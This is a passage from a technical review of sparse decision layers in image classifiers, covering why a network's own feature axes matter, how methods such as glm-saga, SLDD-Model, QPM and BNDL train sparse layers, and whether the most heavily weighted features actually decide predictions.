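The effect is much larger in 2,048 dimensions. A random rotation makes any class's weights look almost exactly like draws from a Gaussian distribution, so a class with a single nonzero weight would end up with 2,048 nonzero weights and a top-5 share of about 1%. The Gaussian baseline is therefore also the top-5 share that the same classifier would have on randomly chosen axes. A different rotation can put all of one class's weight on a single feature, and a more general linear change can do this for every class at once by using the class scores as the features.

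Standardising the features does not help, because one can standardise the rotated features too. Using differences between classes does not help either, because they rotate along with the weights. The top-k share is meaningful only if there is some reason to prefer the network's own axes.

### What makes a network's own axes special

The main reason is the ReLU, which acts on each feature separately. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which invertible linear changes before an activation function have an equivalent linear change after it. For the ReLU, these are only reorderings of the features and multiplications by positive numbers. A 45° rotation, for example, does not qualify because it turns the feature vector (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU cannot output a negative number. With no activation function, every invertible linear change qualifies. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025)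 argues that activation functions that act on each feature separately break the symmetry between directions, so a network's activations may cluster along the axes.

This makes the axes special to the network, but not necessarily meaningful to people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether people could interpret them in AlexNet, an early image classifier. It compared the image regions where each of 256 units responded most strongly with regions labelled by concept, then counted how many distinct concepts had a matching unit. Randomly rotating the axes reduced that count by 80%, although the rotation destroyed no information. When the researchers retrained the later layers of a similar network, accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated features and 51.9% without rotation.

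Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation on three ImageNet networks. The number of interpretable units fell in an ordinary ResNet-50. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there. This is fairly good evidence that the ReLU is responsible. However, the two networks without it had far fewer units that matched a concept before the rotation, so the number had less room to fall.

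*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that different networks should arrive at the same axes. The argument applies to two ReLU networks whose values at two adjacent layers are related by linear maps. Each ReLU creates a kink in its network's function where the unit crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove a kink. Every unit that the task requires in one network must therefore match a unit in the other, up to scale.

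Real networks meet this condition only roughly. Godfrey and colleagues used a linear map to connect the early layers of one small CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. An unrestricted map nearly preserved the original accuracy. A map that could only reorder and rescale the features lost noticeably more accuracy, although the loss was below 10% at all but one layer. So separately trained networks seem to partly share their axes.

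### Requiring non-negative values

Researchers can also design training to favor particular axes. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) modifies a method that trains a network without labels, by giving similar features to altered copies of the same image. The usual training objective depends only on how similar the feature vectors are to each other, so rotating all of them together gives an equally good solution. Forbidding negative features rules out most rotations. The features are then unique up to order and scale, provided that each underlying class has at least one image that belongs to it alone.

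Hu and colleagues require both the features and the decision weights to be non-negative. Their guarantee covers a feature only if some row of the weight matrix has its single nonzero entry at that feature and there are enough zeros elsewhere, and it does not fix the feature's scale. They treat the existence of such a row as a reasonable assumption and infer that there are enough other zeros from the overall sparsity of the trained weights, although sparse weights can still lack zeros in the right places. Non-negativity alone accounts for most of the gain in sparsity they report on CIFAR-100, and it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.6% to 76.7%.

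Requiring non-negative weights still allows a common shift. Adding the same large enough vector to every class's weights makes the weights of any softmax layer non-negative without changing its predictions. In the two-class example, both (4, 4, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) satisfy the constraint.

### Which comparisons are fair

Researchers can most safely compare sparsity between layers fitted to the same standardised features with the same type of penalty, such as the sparse layers that Wong and colleagues obtain at different penalty strengths. These layers have the same scale, axes and rule for the shift. Researchers can also compare classes within one layer after multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation.

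The weights in a network's original decision layer usually apply to unstandardised features. Before comparing them with a sparse replacement, one should convert them to the standardised scale, then subtract each feature's median weight across the classes in both layers. Otherwise some of the apparent gain in concentration may come from a change of units or a shift common to all classes. Counts of nonzero weights require only the median subtraction, because rescaling doesn't change them.

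Different networks are harder to compare. Besides these corrections, both should have a ReLU before the decision layer, and each top-k share needs a baseline for its network's number of features. Even then, one network may use four correlated features to represent what another represents with one, which lowers its share without making its decisions harder to understand. Between a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, a difference in top-k share is very weak evidence of a difference in interpretability, because there is much less reason to prefer ConvNeXt's own axes to any others.

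## How sparse decision layers are trained and what accuracy they keep

On ImageNet, the sparse layers of Wong and colleagues keep most of a dense layer's accuracy with about 20 to 30 features per class. Reducing the number to five has usually involved training the features as well, which produces a different network from the original.

### Fitting a sparse layer to a frozen network

With the feature extractor frozen, Wong and colleagues compute the standardised deep features of every training image. They then fit a new decision layer that minimises

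(1/N) × Σ −ln p_i + λ × [α × Σ|w| + ((1 − α)/2) × Σw²]

where p_i is the probability that the layer gives to the correct class of image i. The first sum runs over the N training images and the other two run over all decision weights.

The first term is the usual training loss, which is small when the correct classes get high probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the elastic net penalty, which excludes the biases, and λ sets its strength. α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between absolute and squared weights, so 1 gives the lasso and 0 gives ridge. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99, which is very close to the lasso.

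Only the absolute part of the penalty produces exact zeros. Moving a weight from zero to a small value w adds λα|w| to the absolute penalty and lowers the training loss by at most g|w|, where g is the steepness of the loss at zero. If g is smaller than λα, the penalty grows by more than the loss falls, so the weight stays at zero. The squared penalty adds only λ(1 − α)w²/2, which is negligible for a tiny w, so ridge alone leaves almost every weight slightly different from zero. Standardising the features matters because the same λ applies to all of them. Without it, a feature with small values would need a large weight, and so incur a higher penalty, to have the same effect on the score.

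Wong and colleagues fit the layer at 100 different penalty strengths (λ). They start at the smallest λ that keeps every weight at zero and end at a thousandth of that value, with each penalty about 7% weaker than the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time. The series of layers, from all zeros to nearly dense, is called the regularisation path.

Existing solvers were too slow to train sparse decision layers on ImageNet, so Wong and colleagues wrote glm-saga, which repeats two steps. First, it takes a gradient step on a small batch of images, changing each weight in the direction that lowers the training loss. Then it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any weight smaller in magnitude than that amount to exactly zero. If the amount is 0.01, a weight of 0.030 becomes 0.020 and a weight of −0.004 becomes 0. It then rescales the weights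 slightly to account for the squared part of the penalty.

Small batches give noisy gradients, which normally force a solver to take smaller and smaller steps. SAGA, the method behind glm-saga, reduces the noise by storing the most recent gradient for each image. On ImageNet, each of these gradients has about two million numbers. The gradient for class c is the prediction error p_c − y_c times the feature vector f, so glm-saga stores only the 1,000 errors for each image and multiplies them by the features when it needs the full gradient.

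On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, glm-saga computed a whole path in 33 minutes, while glmnet, a widely used package, took nearly 13 hours. Some of this difference is due to hardware, since glm-saga ran on a graphics card and glmnet on a six-core processor. The ImageNet path took about six hours.

To choose a point on the regularization path, Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on them is within 5% of the best layer's. They describe this tolerance as illustrative. A stricter tolerance would select a layer with more features, so the figure of 20 to 30 features per class depends partly on the accuracy loss they allowed.

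### What the frozen features allow

On ImageNet, the dense ResNet-50 classified 74.03% of the test images correctly, and the sparse version classified 72.24% correctly. The drop in accuracy was larger for some other networks and datasets.

| Network and data | Dense | Sparse | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.03% | 72.24% | 1.79 |
| Wider network, ImageNet | 77.07% | 73.48% | 3.59 |
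| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.23% | 59.99% | 1.24 |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | 83.30% | 77.40% | 5.90 |
| Robust ResNet-50, Places-10 | 80.20% | 77.80% | 2.40 |

The robust networks learned through adversarial training to resist small, deliberate changes to their images. They lost less accuracy than the standard networks but started out less accurate. Places-10 shows the largest loss even though it has only ten classes, all scenes such as bridges and ski slopes, so having few classes does not guarantee a small loss.

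Two layers with similar accuracy can still make different decisions. With accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24%, both layers could be right on as few as 46% of the images. The overlap is probably much higher because they use the same features. But the sparse layer is a new classifier, and its weights explain its own decisions rather than those of the dense layer it replaced.

### Training the features to fit the layer

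Accuracy is much harder to keep with only five frozen features per class. When Norrenbrock and colleagues used glm-saga to fit an ImageNet layer with an average of at most five features per class, accuracy fell to 58.0%, from 76.1% for their dense ResNet-50. That dense model was slightly more accurate than the one Wong and colleagues used.

Their solution was to let the features adapt to the sparse layer. They call the result an SLDD-Model, short for "Sparse Low-Dimensional Decision", and build it in four stages:

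1. Train a dense network with an additional "feature diversity loss".
2. Select 50 features, using a version of glm-saga that treats all of a feature's weights as a group and adds one feature at a time.
3. Compute a regularisation path for the selected features, take a layer with an average of at most ten features per class, and delete its smallest weights until the average is five.
4. Fix this layer and train the rest of the network for 40 more epochs, or passes through the training images.

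The diversity loss encourages features to respond to different parts of the image. It converts each feature map into shares that add up to one, then scales them by the feature's value and its weight for the predicted class. It then takes the largest scaled share at each location and adds these up over the image. Training rewards a high total because the total is highest when the important features peak in different places.

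On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues skipped the first stage and started from a pretrained network. They also built a version that could use any of the 2,048 features.

| ImageNet accuracy, five features per class | 2,048 features available | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 62.2% | 44.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 76.7% | 72.8% |

The 62.2% in the table is about four points higher than the 58.0% from glm-saga alone, although both layers use five features per class from the same frozen set. The only apparent difference is that the more accurate layer started with up to ten features per class and then had its smallest weights removed. This probably helps because a stronger penalty also shrinks the weights that survive, so a weaker penalty followed by pruning leaves them closer to their best values.

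Fine-tuning has a much larger effect, adding 14.5 points of accuracy with all features available and 28 points with only 50. With all features, the fine-tuned sparse model is more accurate than the dense network (76.7% vs. 76.1%), but it was trained for 40 more epochs, so the difference is not good evidence that sparsity improves accuracy.

Losses were also small on four datasets with classes that look alike: CUB, NABirds (a larger set of North American birds), and one set each of aircraft and cars. A ResNet-50 with five features per class lost 0.1 to 0.4 points of accuracy when it could use all its features and 1.3 to 2.7 points when it was limited to 50 in total. Accuracy changed little with the number of features per class until it fell below five. *MonoQPM* similarly reports no significant gain from allowing more than five per class in QPM, a later model from the same group. These results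 are a better reason for choosing five than Miller's paper on memory, although they show how many features the classifier needs, not how many a reader can follow.

Fine-tuning does not always improve accuracy. It lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy on NABirds from 72.8% to 64.6% when the model could use all its features. The standard deviation across five runs was 22.8 points, so at least one run probably failed badly. With a pool of 50 features, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 71.0% to 80.5%.

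### Exactly five equal weights

The weights of an SLDD-Model differ in size and sign, and some classes have more nonzero weights than others. Norrenbrock and colleagues removed these differences in the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), where every decision weight is 0 or 1, every class has exactly five 1s, and there are no biases. The score of a class is therefore the sum of its five features.

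QPM starts from a dense network and has to choose which 50 features to keep and which five to assign to each class. It makes both choices together by maximising

Σ A_cd W_cd z_d − Σ R_de z_d z_e + Σ B_d z_d

Here z_d is 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 if it does not, and W_cd is 1 if class c uses feature d. The other symbols are constants that come from the dense network:

- A_cd is the correlation between the value of feature d and whether an image belongs to class c. The first sum therefore favours features that respond to the classes that use them.
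- R_de is high when features d and e correlate with the same classes, so the second sum discourages near-duplicates.
- B_d is higher for features that respond in a small part of the image.

The problem is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns together. The solution must keep exactly 50 features, give each class exactly five of them, and never give two classes the same five. The last condition is easy to meet, since 50 features allow 2,118,760 different sets of five.

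The optimiser Gurobi solves a slightly relaxed version of this problem in about 11 hours for ImageNet. The feature extractor then trains for 40 epochs with the assignment fixed, as in the SLDD-Model, which takes about 60 hours. A better solution to the quadratic problem does not necessarily produce a better classifier. With three days of computation on CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues found assignments that scored 0.5% higher on average, but the resulting accuracy was 0.1 points lower.

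The table shows their results for ResNet-50. It includes Q-SENN, an earlier model by the same group whose weights can take three values: zero, a positive number and its negative.

| Model | Features per class | Total features (CUB / ImageNet) | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 / 2,048 | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| glm-saga alone | 5 | 809 / 1,627 | 78.0% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 50 / 50 | 84.5% | 72.7% |
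| Q-SENN | 5 | 50 / 50 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 5 | 50 / 50 | 85.1% | 74.2% |

QPM is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the dense network on CUB and 1.9 points less accurate on ImageNet. It is the most accurate of the sparse models on CUB, where the researchers cropped every image to the bird, and about as accurate as Q-SENN on ImageNet. Giving every class exactly five features seems to help, since a version that averaged five features per class reached 84.3% on CUB, compared with 85.1% for the standard version.

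One drawback is that QPM cannot count a feature against a class. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every bird species except one has a black beak. The simplest rule would subtract a "black beak" feature from the exception's score, but QPM might have to assign that feature to all the other species.

QPM's design fixes how concentrated the weights are. Each class has five equal weights, so its top-1 share is 20%, its top-5 share is 100% and its participation ratio is 5, regardless of the images. The five features may still not matter equally, because their standard deviations are equal when fine-tuning begins but can drift apart as the features adapt.

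Several newer models keep this type of layer and change the features or the assignment. *CHiQPM* adds a constraint that makes more pairs of similar classes share all but one of their features, which is rare in QPM. It also passes the features through a ReLU, so that they can only add to a score, and trains them with a new loss. The model keeps 99% of the dense network's accuracy and more than halves the gap to it on ImageNet. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts QPM to visual foundation models, large pretrained networks that can serve many tasks. MonoQPM leaves the trained network as it is and splits polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things, into separate concepts, so that each class uses only the concepts that apply to it.

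### A Bayesian layer with non-negative weights

The Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer (BNDL) of Hu and colleagues gives each weight w a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before training. This prior is a gamma distribution with density exp(−w), so small weights are more plausible than large ones. The features also have gamma priors.

BNDL is closely related to the penalty of Wong and colleagues, although Hu and colleagues contrast the two and say that the penalty often reduces accuracy. Because the negative logarithm of exp(−w) is w, searching for the single most probable set of weights would add the sum of the weights to the training loss. For non-negative weights, this sum is exactly the lasso penalty.

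BNDL estimates a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The exact distributions are too hard to compute, so it approximates them with Weibull distributions, which have similar shapes and are easy to sample. To draw a value from a Weibull distribution with scale m and shape k, one takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

m × (−ln(1 − u))^(1/k)

For example, m = 1, k = 2 and u = 0.5 give about 0.83. Since the formula is smooth in m and k, ordinary gradient descent can adjust both. Each weight has its own m and k, while the network computes new values of m and k for the features of each image.

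Training maximises the expected log-probability of the correct labels, minus two penalties for moving the Weibull distributions of the features and the weights away from their gamma priors. After training, the variation in a prediction across repeated samples gives an estimate of its uncertainty.

The prior favours small weights but does not make them exactly zero. To control the number of zeros, Hu and colleagues replace each weight w with ReLU(w − t), where t is a constant they choose. Any weight below t becomes zero and the others shrink by t. glm-saga applies the same operation after every gradient step, but BNDL builds it into the layer.

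Hu and colleagues compared BNDL with dense layers on ResNets and on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained the ResNets with BNDL from scratch but started the ViT from pretrained weights.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, dense layer | 94.98% | 74.62% | 75.33% |
| ResNet, BNDL | 95.54% | 79.82% | 77.01% |
| ViT, dense layer | 95.51% | 84.15% | 80.33% |
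| ViT, BNDL | 96.34% | 85.16% | 81.29% |

BNDL is more accurate than the dense layer in every column, with the largest gain, 5.2 points, for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. But the dense layer is a fairly weak baseline there. MC Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units, reached 78.12%, only 1.7 points below BNDL. Hu and colleagues also took some of the comparison figures from earlier papers, whose models may have been trained differently.

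In a separate experiment, they froze a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only the new layer, reaching 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24% of the layer's weights nonzero. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that glm-saga alone reached 58.0% at a similar sparsity, about five weights per class.

The layer may explain only part of this gap of nearly 18 points, because the two groups may have started from different pretrained networks. BNDL also trains functions that turn the network's features into the non-negative ones that the weights multiply. If these functions mix the original features, the weights apply to the mixtures, which can make the layer much sparser without simplifying the classifier. However, Hu and colleagues compared BNDL with the method of Wong and colleagues on the same frozen networks, which is better evidence than a comparison across papers. BNDL was generally more accurate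 at the same sparsity.

### The disentanglement guarantee

Hu and colleagues also argue that BNDL provably learns some disentangled features, meaning features that separate different sources of variation in the images. They use a theorem by Gillis and Rajkó about splitting a non-negative matrix into two non-negative factors. Here the matrix Y has a row for each image and a column for each class, and its factors are the features and the decision weights. They conclude from the theorem that a feature is guaranteed to be unique, up to scale, if some class uses only that feature and there are enough zeros elsewhere.

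QPM, for example, cannot meet these conditions because each of its classes uses five features. The theorem also requires a factorisation with no error, but a trained classifier makes mistakes.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the number of features to equal the rank of Y, the number of its linearly independent columns. The rank cannot exceed the number of classes, but Hu and colleagues evaluate more than 1,000 features on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and more than 100 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The theorem therefore does not cover these networks, however sparse their weights are.

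The experimental evidence for disentanglement is stronger. Hu and colleagues estimated how much information about the image each feature adds once all the other features are known. On ImageNet, the average over all features was 0.0044 for BNDL and 0.0023 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so BNDL's features seem to overlap less. This does not establish that the features are interpretable, because a feature can carry unique information and still mean nothing to a person.

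### How training determines the sparsity a layer can reach

Two experiments by Norrenbrock and colleagues show that attainable sparsity depends on how the original network was trained. In the first, on CUB, dense ResNet-50s reached 86.6% accuracy both with and without the feature diversity loss. Fitting sparse layers with five features per class lowered accuracy to 84.0% with the loss and 81.8% without it, before any fine-tuning.

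The second experiment compares two sets of pretrained ResNet-50 weights from PyTorch. With the older set, V1, glm-saga needed five features per class to reach 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet. With the newer set, V2, it reached 66% with 1.1 features per class. The architecture, dataset and solver were the same, so the difference must come from how the two networks were trained.

The V2 layer is far sparser than V1 by any measure in this report, but it is probably no easier to learn from. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much of a feature's total response comes from the class that activates it most. The average was 0.6% for V1 and 7.4% for V2. They concluded that V2's features are already very specific to single classes, so they used V1 in their own experiments.

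The regularisation path is a similarly limited guide to the original network. The order in which features enter the path shows which are useful to a classifier that can use only a few. Wong and colleagues suggest that this order may also indicate how useful features are to the standard dense classifier, but the two can differ. If the dense layer spreads its weight over several similar features, a near-lasso penalty may admit one early and the others much later, although the dense layer relies on all of them.

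A sparse layer trained on frozen features shows that a few of those features per class are enough to reach a certain accuracy. If the features are trained together with the layer, this finding no longer applies to the original network. With the 50 features that the SLDD-Model selected on ImageNet, accuracy was only 44.8% before fine-tuning and 72.8% after it, so the higher figure depends on the later training.

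## Whether the heaviest weights decide the prediction

The top-k weight share measures how concentrated a class's weight is. Showing that a few features decide the class also requires testing the classifier with only those features and then without them. The features with the heaviest weights are sufficient if the classifier makes the same predictions using only them, and necessary if its predictions fail without them. A group of features can meet either condition without meeting the other.

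### What a large share guarantees

Suppose every feature lies between 0 and M and the absolute weights of a class add up to T. If a researcher keeps the top k weights and deletes the rest, the class's score changes by at most

M × T × (1 − S_k)

where S_k is the top-k share. The deleted weights add up to T × (1 − S_k), and none of them multiplies a feature larger than M. The winning class is certain to stay ahead of a competitor if its lead is larger than the two classes' limits combined. With M = 1, T = 10 and a share of 95% in both classes, each score can change by at most 0.5, so any lead above 1 is safe, but a lead of 0.8 may not be.

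A high share therefore guarantees that the heaviest weights decide the prediction when one class wins clearly, but not when the scores are close. In close cases, the competing classes may also have the same heavy features. If two classes have the same heavy weights, as in the earlier example, keeping only those weights would produce a tie. The limit is also a worst case, so a low share doesn't prove that the heaviest weights are insufficient, which has to be tested by experiment.

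### The ten heaviest features on ImageNet

Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of their dense and sparse layers with only the ten most heavily weighted features for each class, and then with only the remaining features.

| Network and data | Dense: all | Top 10 | Rest | Sparse: all | Top 10 | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
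| Wider network, ImageNet | 77.07% | 72.42% | 48.75% | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Robust ResNet-50, Places-10 | 80.20% | 76.10% | 76.40% | 77.80% | 76.60% | 40.20% |

In the dense ImageNet layer of the standard ResNet-50, the ten features with the heaviest weights for each class give nearly four fifths of the full accuracy, though they would hold only 2% to 3% of a class's total weight if the weights followed the Gaussian or Laplace baseline. The other 2,038 features alone are almost as accurate as those ten. The two accuracies add up to 113.68%, so both parts must be right on at least 13.68% of the images, and probably on many more. The evidence for the correct class is redundant in those images, since either part is enough to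 predict it.

The sparse layer keeps almost all its accuracy with only its top ten features and loses most of it without them. Wong and colleagues conclude that these features are necessary and, to a large extent, sufficient. That is a fair description of the sparse layer, but part of the contrast comes from how many features remain. The sparse layer uses 20 to 30 features per class, so removing the top ten leaves 10 to 20, compared with 2,038 in the dense layer. The top ten are also necessary only for this layer. The network still computes thousands of other features, many of them informative, but the sparse layer gives them zero weight and so cannot use them.

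Places-10 shows the redundancy most clearly. The standard network's dense layer is slightly more accurate with only the ten heaviest features per class than with all of them, yet removing those ten lowers accuracy by only 2.1 points. The ten features are therefore enough to reproduce the classifier's accuracy but hardly necessary for it. The same network's sparse layer has identical accuracy with all its features and with only the top ten, and exactly chance accuracy with the rest. This is probably because no class has more than ten nonzero weights, so keeping only the top ten deletes none of them and removing the top ten deletes them all.

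In the adversarially robust ImageNet network, by contrast, the heavy and light features seem to complement each other more than they duplicate each other. Deleting the ten heaviest features lowers the dense layer's accuracy by 26.6 points, compared with 18.8 for the standard network, but those ten features alone achieve less than half of the full accuracy. Even the sparse layer loses 14 points when it keeps only ten features per class. Wong and colleagues' study with human annotators used a similar sparse layer for a robust ResNet-50 that averaged 39 features per class, so ten may be only a small part of what this layer uses.

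### What deletion does to the scores

Deleting a weight has the same effect on the score as setting its feature to zero. Zero is the average value of a feature in a layer fitted to standardised features, but the lowest possible value in the original dense layer of a ResNet-50, whose features are never negative. Deleting a weight is therefore a harsher change for the dense layer, and it may lower some classes' scores much more than others.

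One text classifier in the same experiment uses BERT, a language model, to detect insulting comments. Its dense layer is 72.72% accurate on a test set in which half the comments are insults. Accuracy falls to exactly 50% whether the layer keeps only its five heaviest features or only the others. A classifier that gives every comment the same label would also score 50%, so each deletion probably pushed all the scores to one side of the cutoff. Adjusting the bias might recover some of the lost accuracy.

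If the same thing happens on ImageNet, the dense figures understate what each part can do, and there is more redundancy than the table shows. Refitting seems to help. Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 58.0% with five features per class, on a slightly more accurate ResNet-50, when the solver chose both the features and their weights.

The heaviest weights can be misleading, as in another BERT classifier, which labels sentences as positive or negative. Its dense layer is 91.5% accurate with all features, about 91% without the five most heavily weighted, and about 53% with only those five.

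### Counting changed decisions

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change, so Srivastava and colleagues counted the changed predictions. In four concept bottleneck models trained on CUB, they removed all but the five weights with the largest absolute values for each bird species, then compared each model's predictions before and after.

| Model | Decision layer before pruning | Changed decisions |
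|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | trained to an NEC of 5 | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | sparse, no NEC limit | 49.21% |
| LaBo | no NEC limit | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | dense, no NEC limit | 98.34% |

For the last three models, the five heaviest concepts are a poor guide to the decision. The pruned version of LM4CV made the same prediction as the original on fewer than one image in 50.

The figure for VLG-CBM is less informative than it looks because the model already averaged five nonzero weights per species, so pruning could only affect species with more than five. The change of 0.12% is about seven test images. This small change confirms that an explanation with five concepts leaves out almost nothing, but that follows from how Srivastava and colleagues built the model. The test doesn't show that only these five concepts could have supported the same decisions.

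LF-CBM's layer is sparse by most standards, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class in its original paper, but half its decisions still changed. A layer can be sparse enough to count as interpretable in one paper and depend on far more concepts than a short explanation would list.

Training LF-CBM with a stricter limit makes the short list complete but lowers accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CUB, its accuracy was 53.5% at an NEC of 5, compared with an average of 69.1% over six settings from 5 to 30. VLG-CBM lost almost no accuracy, with 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and an average of 75.82%. So whether five weights are enough depends on the concepts as well as the penalty.

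The count of changed decisions is also limited, because corrections and new mistakes count the same. It would be much more informative alongside the pruned model's accuracy and the result of deleting the five heaviest weights instead of keeping them.

### Large weights in the rest of the network

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual weights of whole networks by absolute size. They call each weight a "neuron", a word that usually means a unit with many weights. They studied LeNet-5 (a small early design), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 images in 100 classes.

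In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero and ranked the weights by how much accuracy fell. The heaviest 10% of weights and the most important 10% overlapped by only slightly more than 25% on CIFAR-10. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size is somewhat related to its importance. The overlap may be low partly because the second ranking is unreliable. Each test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points, and most of a ResNet's millions of weights must be tied or nearly tied. Chen and colleagues also consider the ranking noisy for the larger networks.

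The second experiment changed a tenth of the weights at once. Adding the same constant to the heaviest tenth of a ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points. The loss was 15 points for the next tenth, 6 for a random tenth and 1 for the lightest. Multiplying or dividing the weights produced larger differences, but these operations change large weights more than small ones. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to trust than those for Mini-ImageNet, where some reported losses exceed 60 points although the networks' accuracy seems to have been only about 35% to 40%.

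Chen and colleagues then deleted each tenth and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs. The networks recovered except when they lost the heaviest tenth. When the researchers divided this tenth more finely, they found that the lasting damage to the ResNets came from deleting a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and that the networks recovered almost fully from the loss of other heavy weights. The size of the lasting damage is unclear, because the paper describes it both as a drop to 10% to 20% below the baseline and, for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, as a fall to chance.

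These results are only indirect evidence about decision weights. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 decision weights among roughly 11 million weights, so they hardly affect the totals. Comparing sizes across layers is also questionable, because rescaling a ReLU unit can move its weights up or down the ranking without changing any prediction. The retraining test does carry over to decision weights, and it distinguishes weights that the current network uses from weights that no others can replace.

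### Do the selected features control the original network?

A sparse layer may rely on different features from the ones that matter to the original network. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) tested this in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*. They trained VGG16, an older image network, on 16 ImageNet classes and took the 8,192 outputs of its last convolutional layer as features. VGG16 itself passes these features through three more layers to reach a decision.

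They replaced those three layers with a decision tree. At each branching point, the tree adds up a few weighted features and sends the image right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. The features are never negative, so setting every feature with a positive weight to zero sends all images left. One can send every image to a chosen class by repeating this along the path to that class and slightly raising the features that favour the path.

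This is certain to work in the tree but might not work in VGG16. When Hada and colleagues made the same changes to VGG16's features, the network assigned nearly all images to the chosen class, whichever of the 16 classes they chose. The changes depended critically on only about 200 features. VGG16 also classified about as well as before when it received only the 1,366 features that the tree used.

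Hada and colleagues repeated the test with a linear layer trained with a lasso penalty to about 83% sparsity. Its test error was 9.84%, compared with 7.9% for the tree and 6.79% for VGG16. Yet changing the features this layer marked as specific to a class did not steer VGG16's predictions for any of the 16 classes. A sparse linear layer can thus be fairly accurate without identifying the features that control the original network's decisions.

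The result doesn't apply directly to the sparsest decision layers. If 83% of the weights are zero, each class still has about 1,400 nonzero weights on average, far more than the 20 to 30 in the sparse layers of Wong and colleagues. A linear layer also replaces three layers in VGG16, but only a single linear layer in a ResNet-50. The same test on a ResNet-50 would show whether the features used by its sparse layer also determine the dense layer's predictions.

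### Many different subsets can work

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that researchers often don't need to choose features carefully. They took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, picked features at random and trained a new linear layer on them for a different dataset. On CIFAR-10, a random 20% of the 2,048 features came within 5% of the accuracy of the full set. Five random picks of that size gave very similar results.

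To reach 90% of the full accuracy, the layer needed about 10% of the features on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. These results suggest that a solver choosing 20 features from 2,048 has many good alternatives. They don't show that a random five or 20 would be enough, because even 10% is about 200 features.

Nanda and colleagues found less redundancy in networks trained with fewer features in the last layer. When that layer had only eight features, the new layer needed about 90% of the full set. The 50-feature pools in Norrenbrock and colleagues' models may therefore contain fewer interchangeable features than an ordinary ResNet-50, which would make the selected features harder to replace.

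Nanda and colleagues also found more redundancy in an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than in a standard one. This seems to conflict with the results of Wong and colleagues, whose robust ImageNet layer did badly with either part of its features alone. But Nanda and colleagues trained a new layer for each subset of features, while Wong and colleagues tested parts of an existing layer. A layer can depend on a particular combination of features even if a retrained layer could do well with a different one.

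When accuracy fell in these experiments, it fell mostly in a few classes. In the keep-and-delete tests, too, the heaviest features may be far from sufficient for some classes, which the average accuracies would not show.

### Why the choice among similar features can be arbitrary

Suppose two features both respond to feathers and are almost perfectly correlated. The lasso tends to keep only the one that is slightly more useful on the training images, because it corrects most of the errors the other could have corrected. The explanation will then include one feature and omit the other.

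The advantage that decides this can be smaller than the sampling noise. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. If a standardised feature has a standard deviation of about 1 within a class, its average over the class has a standard error of about 0.03. If two features' averages differ by less than that, their order could easily reverse in a new sample of images.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes the lasso's choice among highly correlated inputs as fairly arbitrary and sensitive to small changes in the training data. *Random lasso* (2011) uses this instability. Different samples should lead to different subsets of variables, and combining those subsets can recover more of the important variables.

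Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, introduced the elastic net partly to address this problem, and they proved a limit on how far the weights of two correlated variables can differ. For the decision layer, the same reasoning gives

|w_i − w_j| ≤ e × √(2(1 − ρ)) / (λ(1 − α))

where w_i and w_j are the weights of two standardised features for one class, ρ is the correlation between the features, and e is the root-mean-square error of the predicted probability for that class. The limit holds if the weights have the same sign or one of them is zero. Identical features have ρ = 1, so they must receive equal weights.

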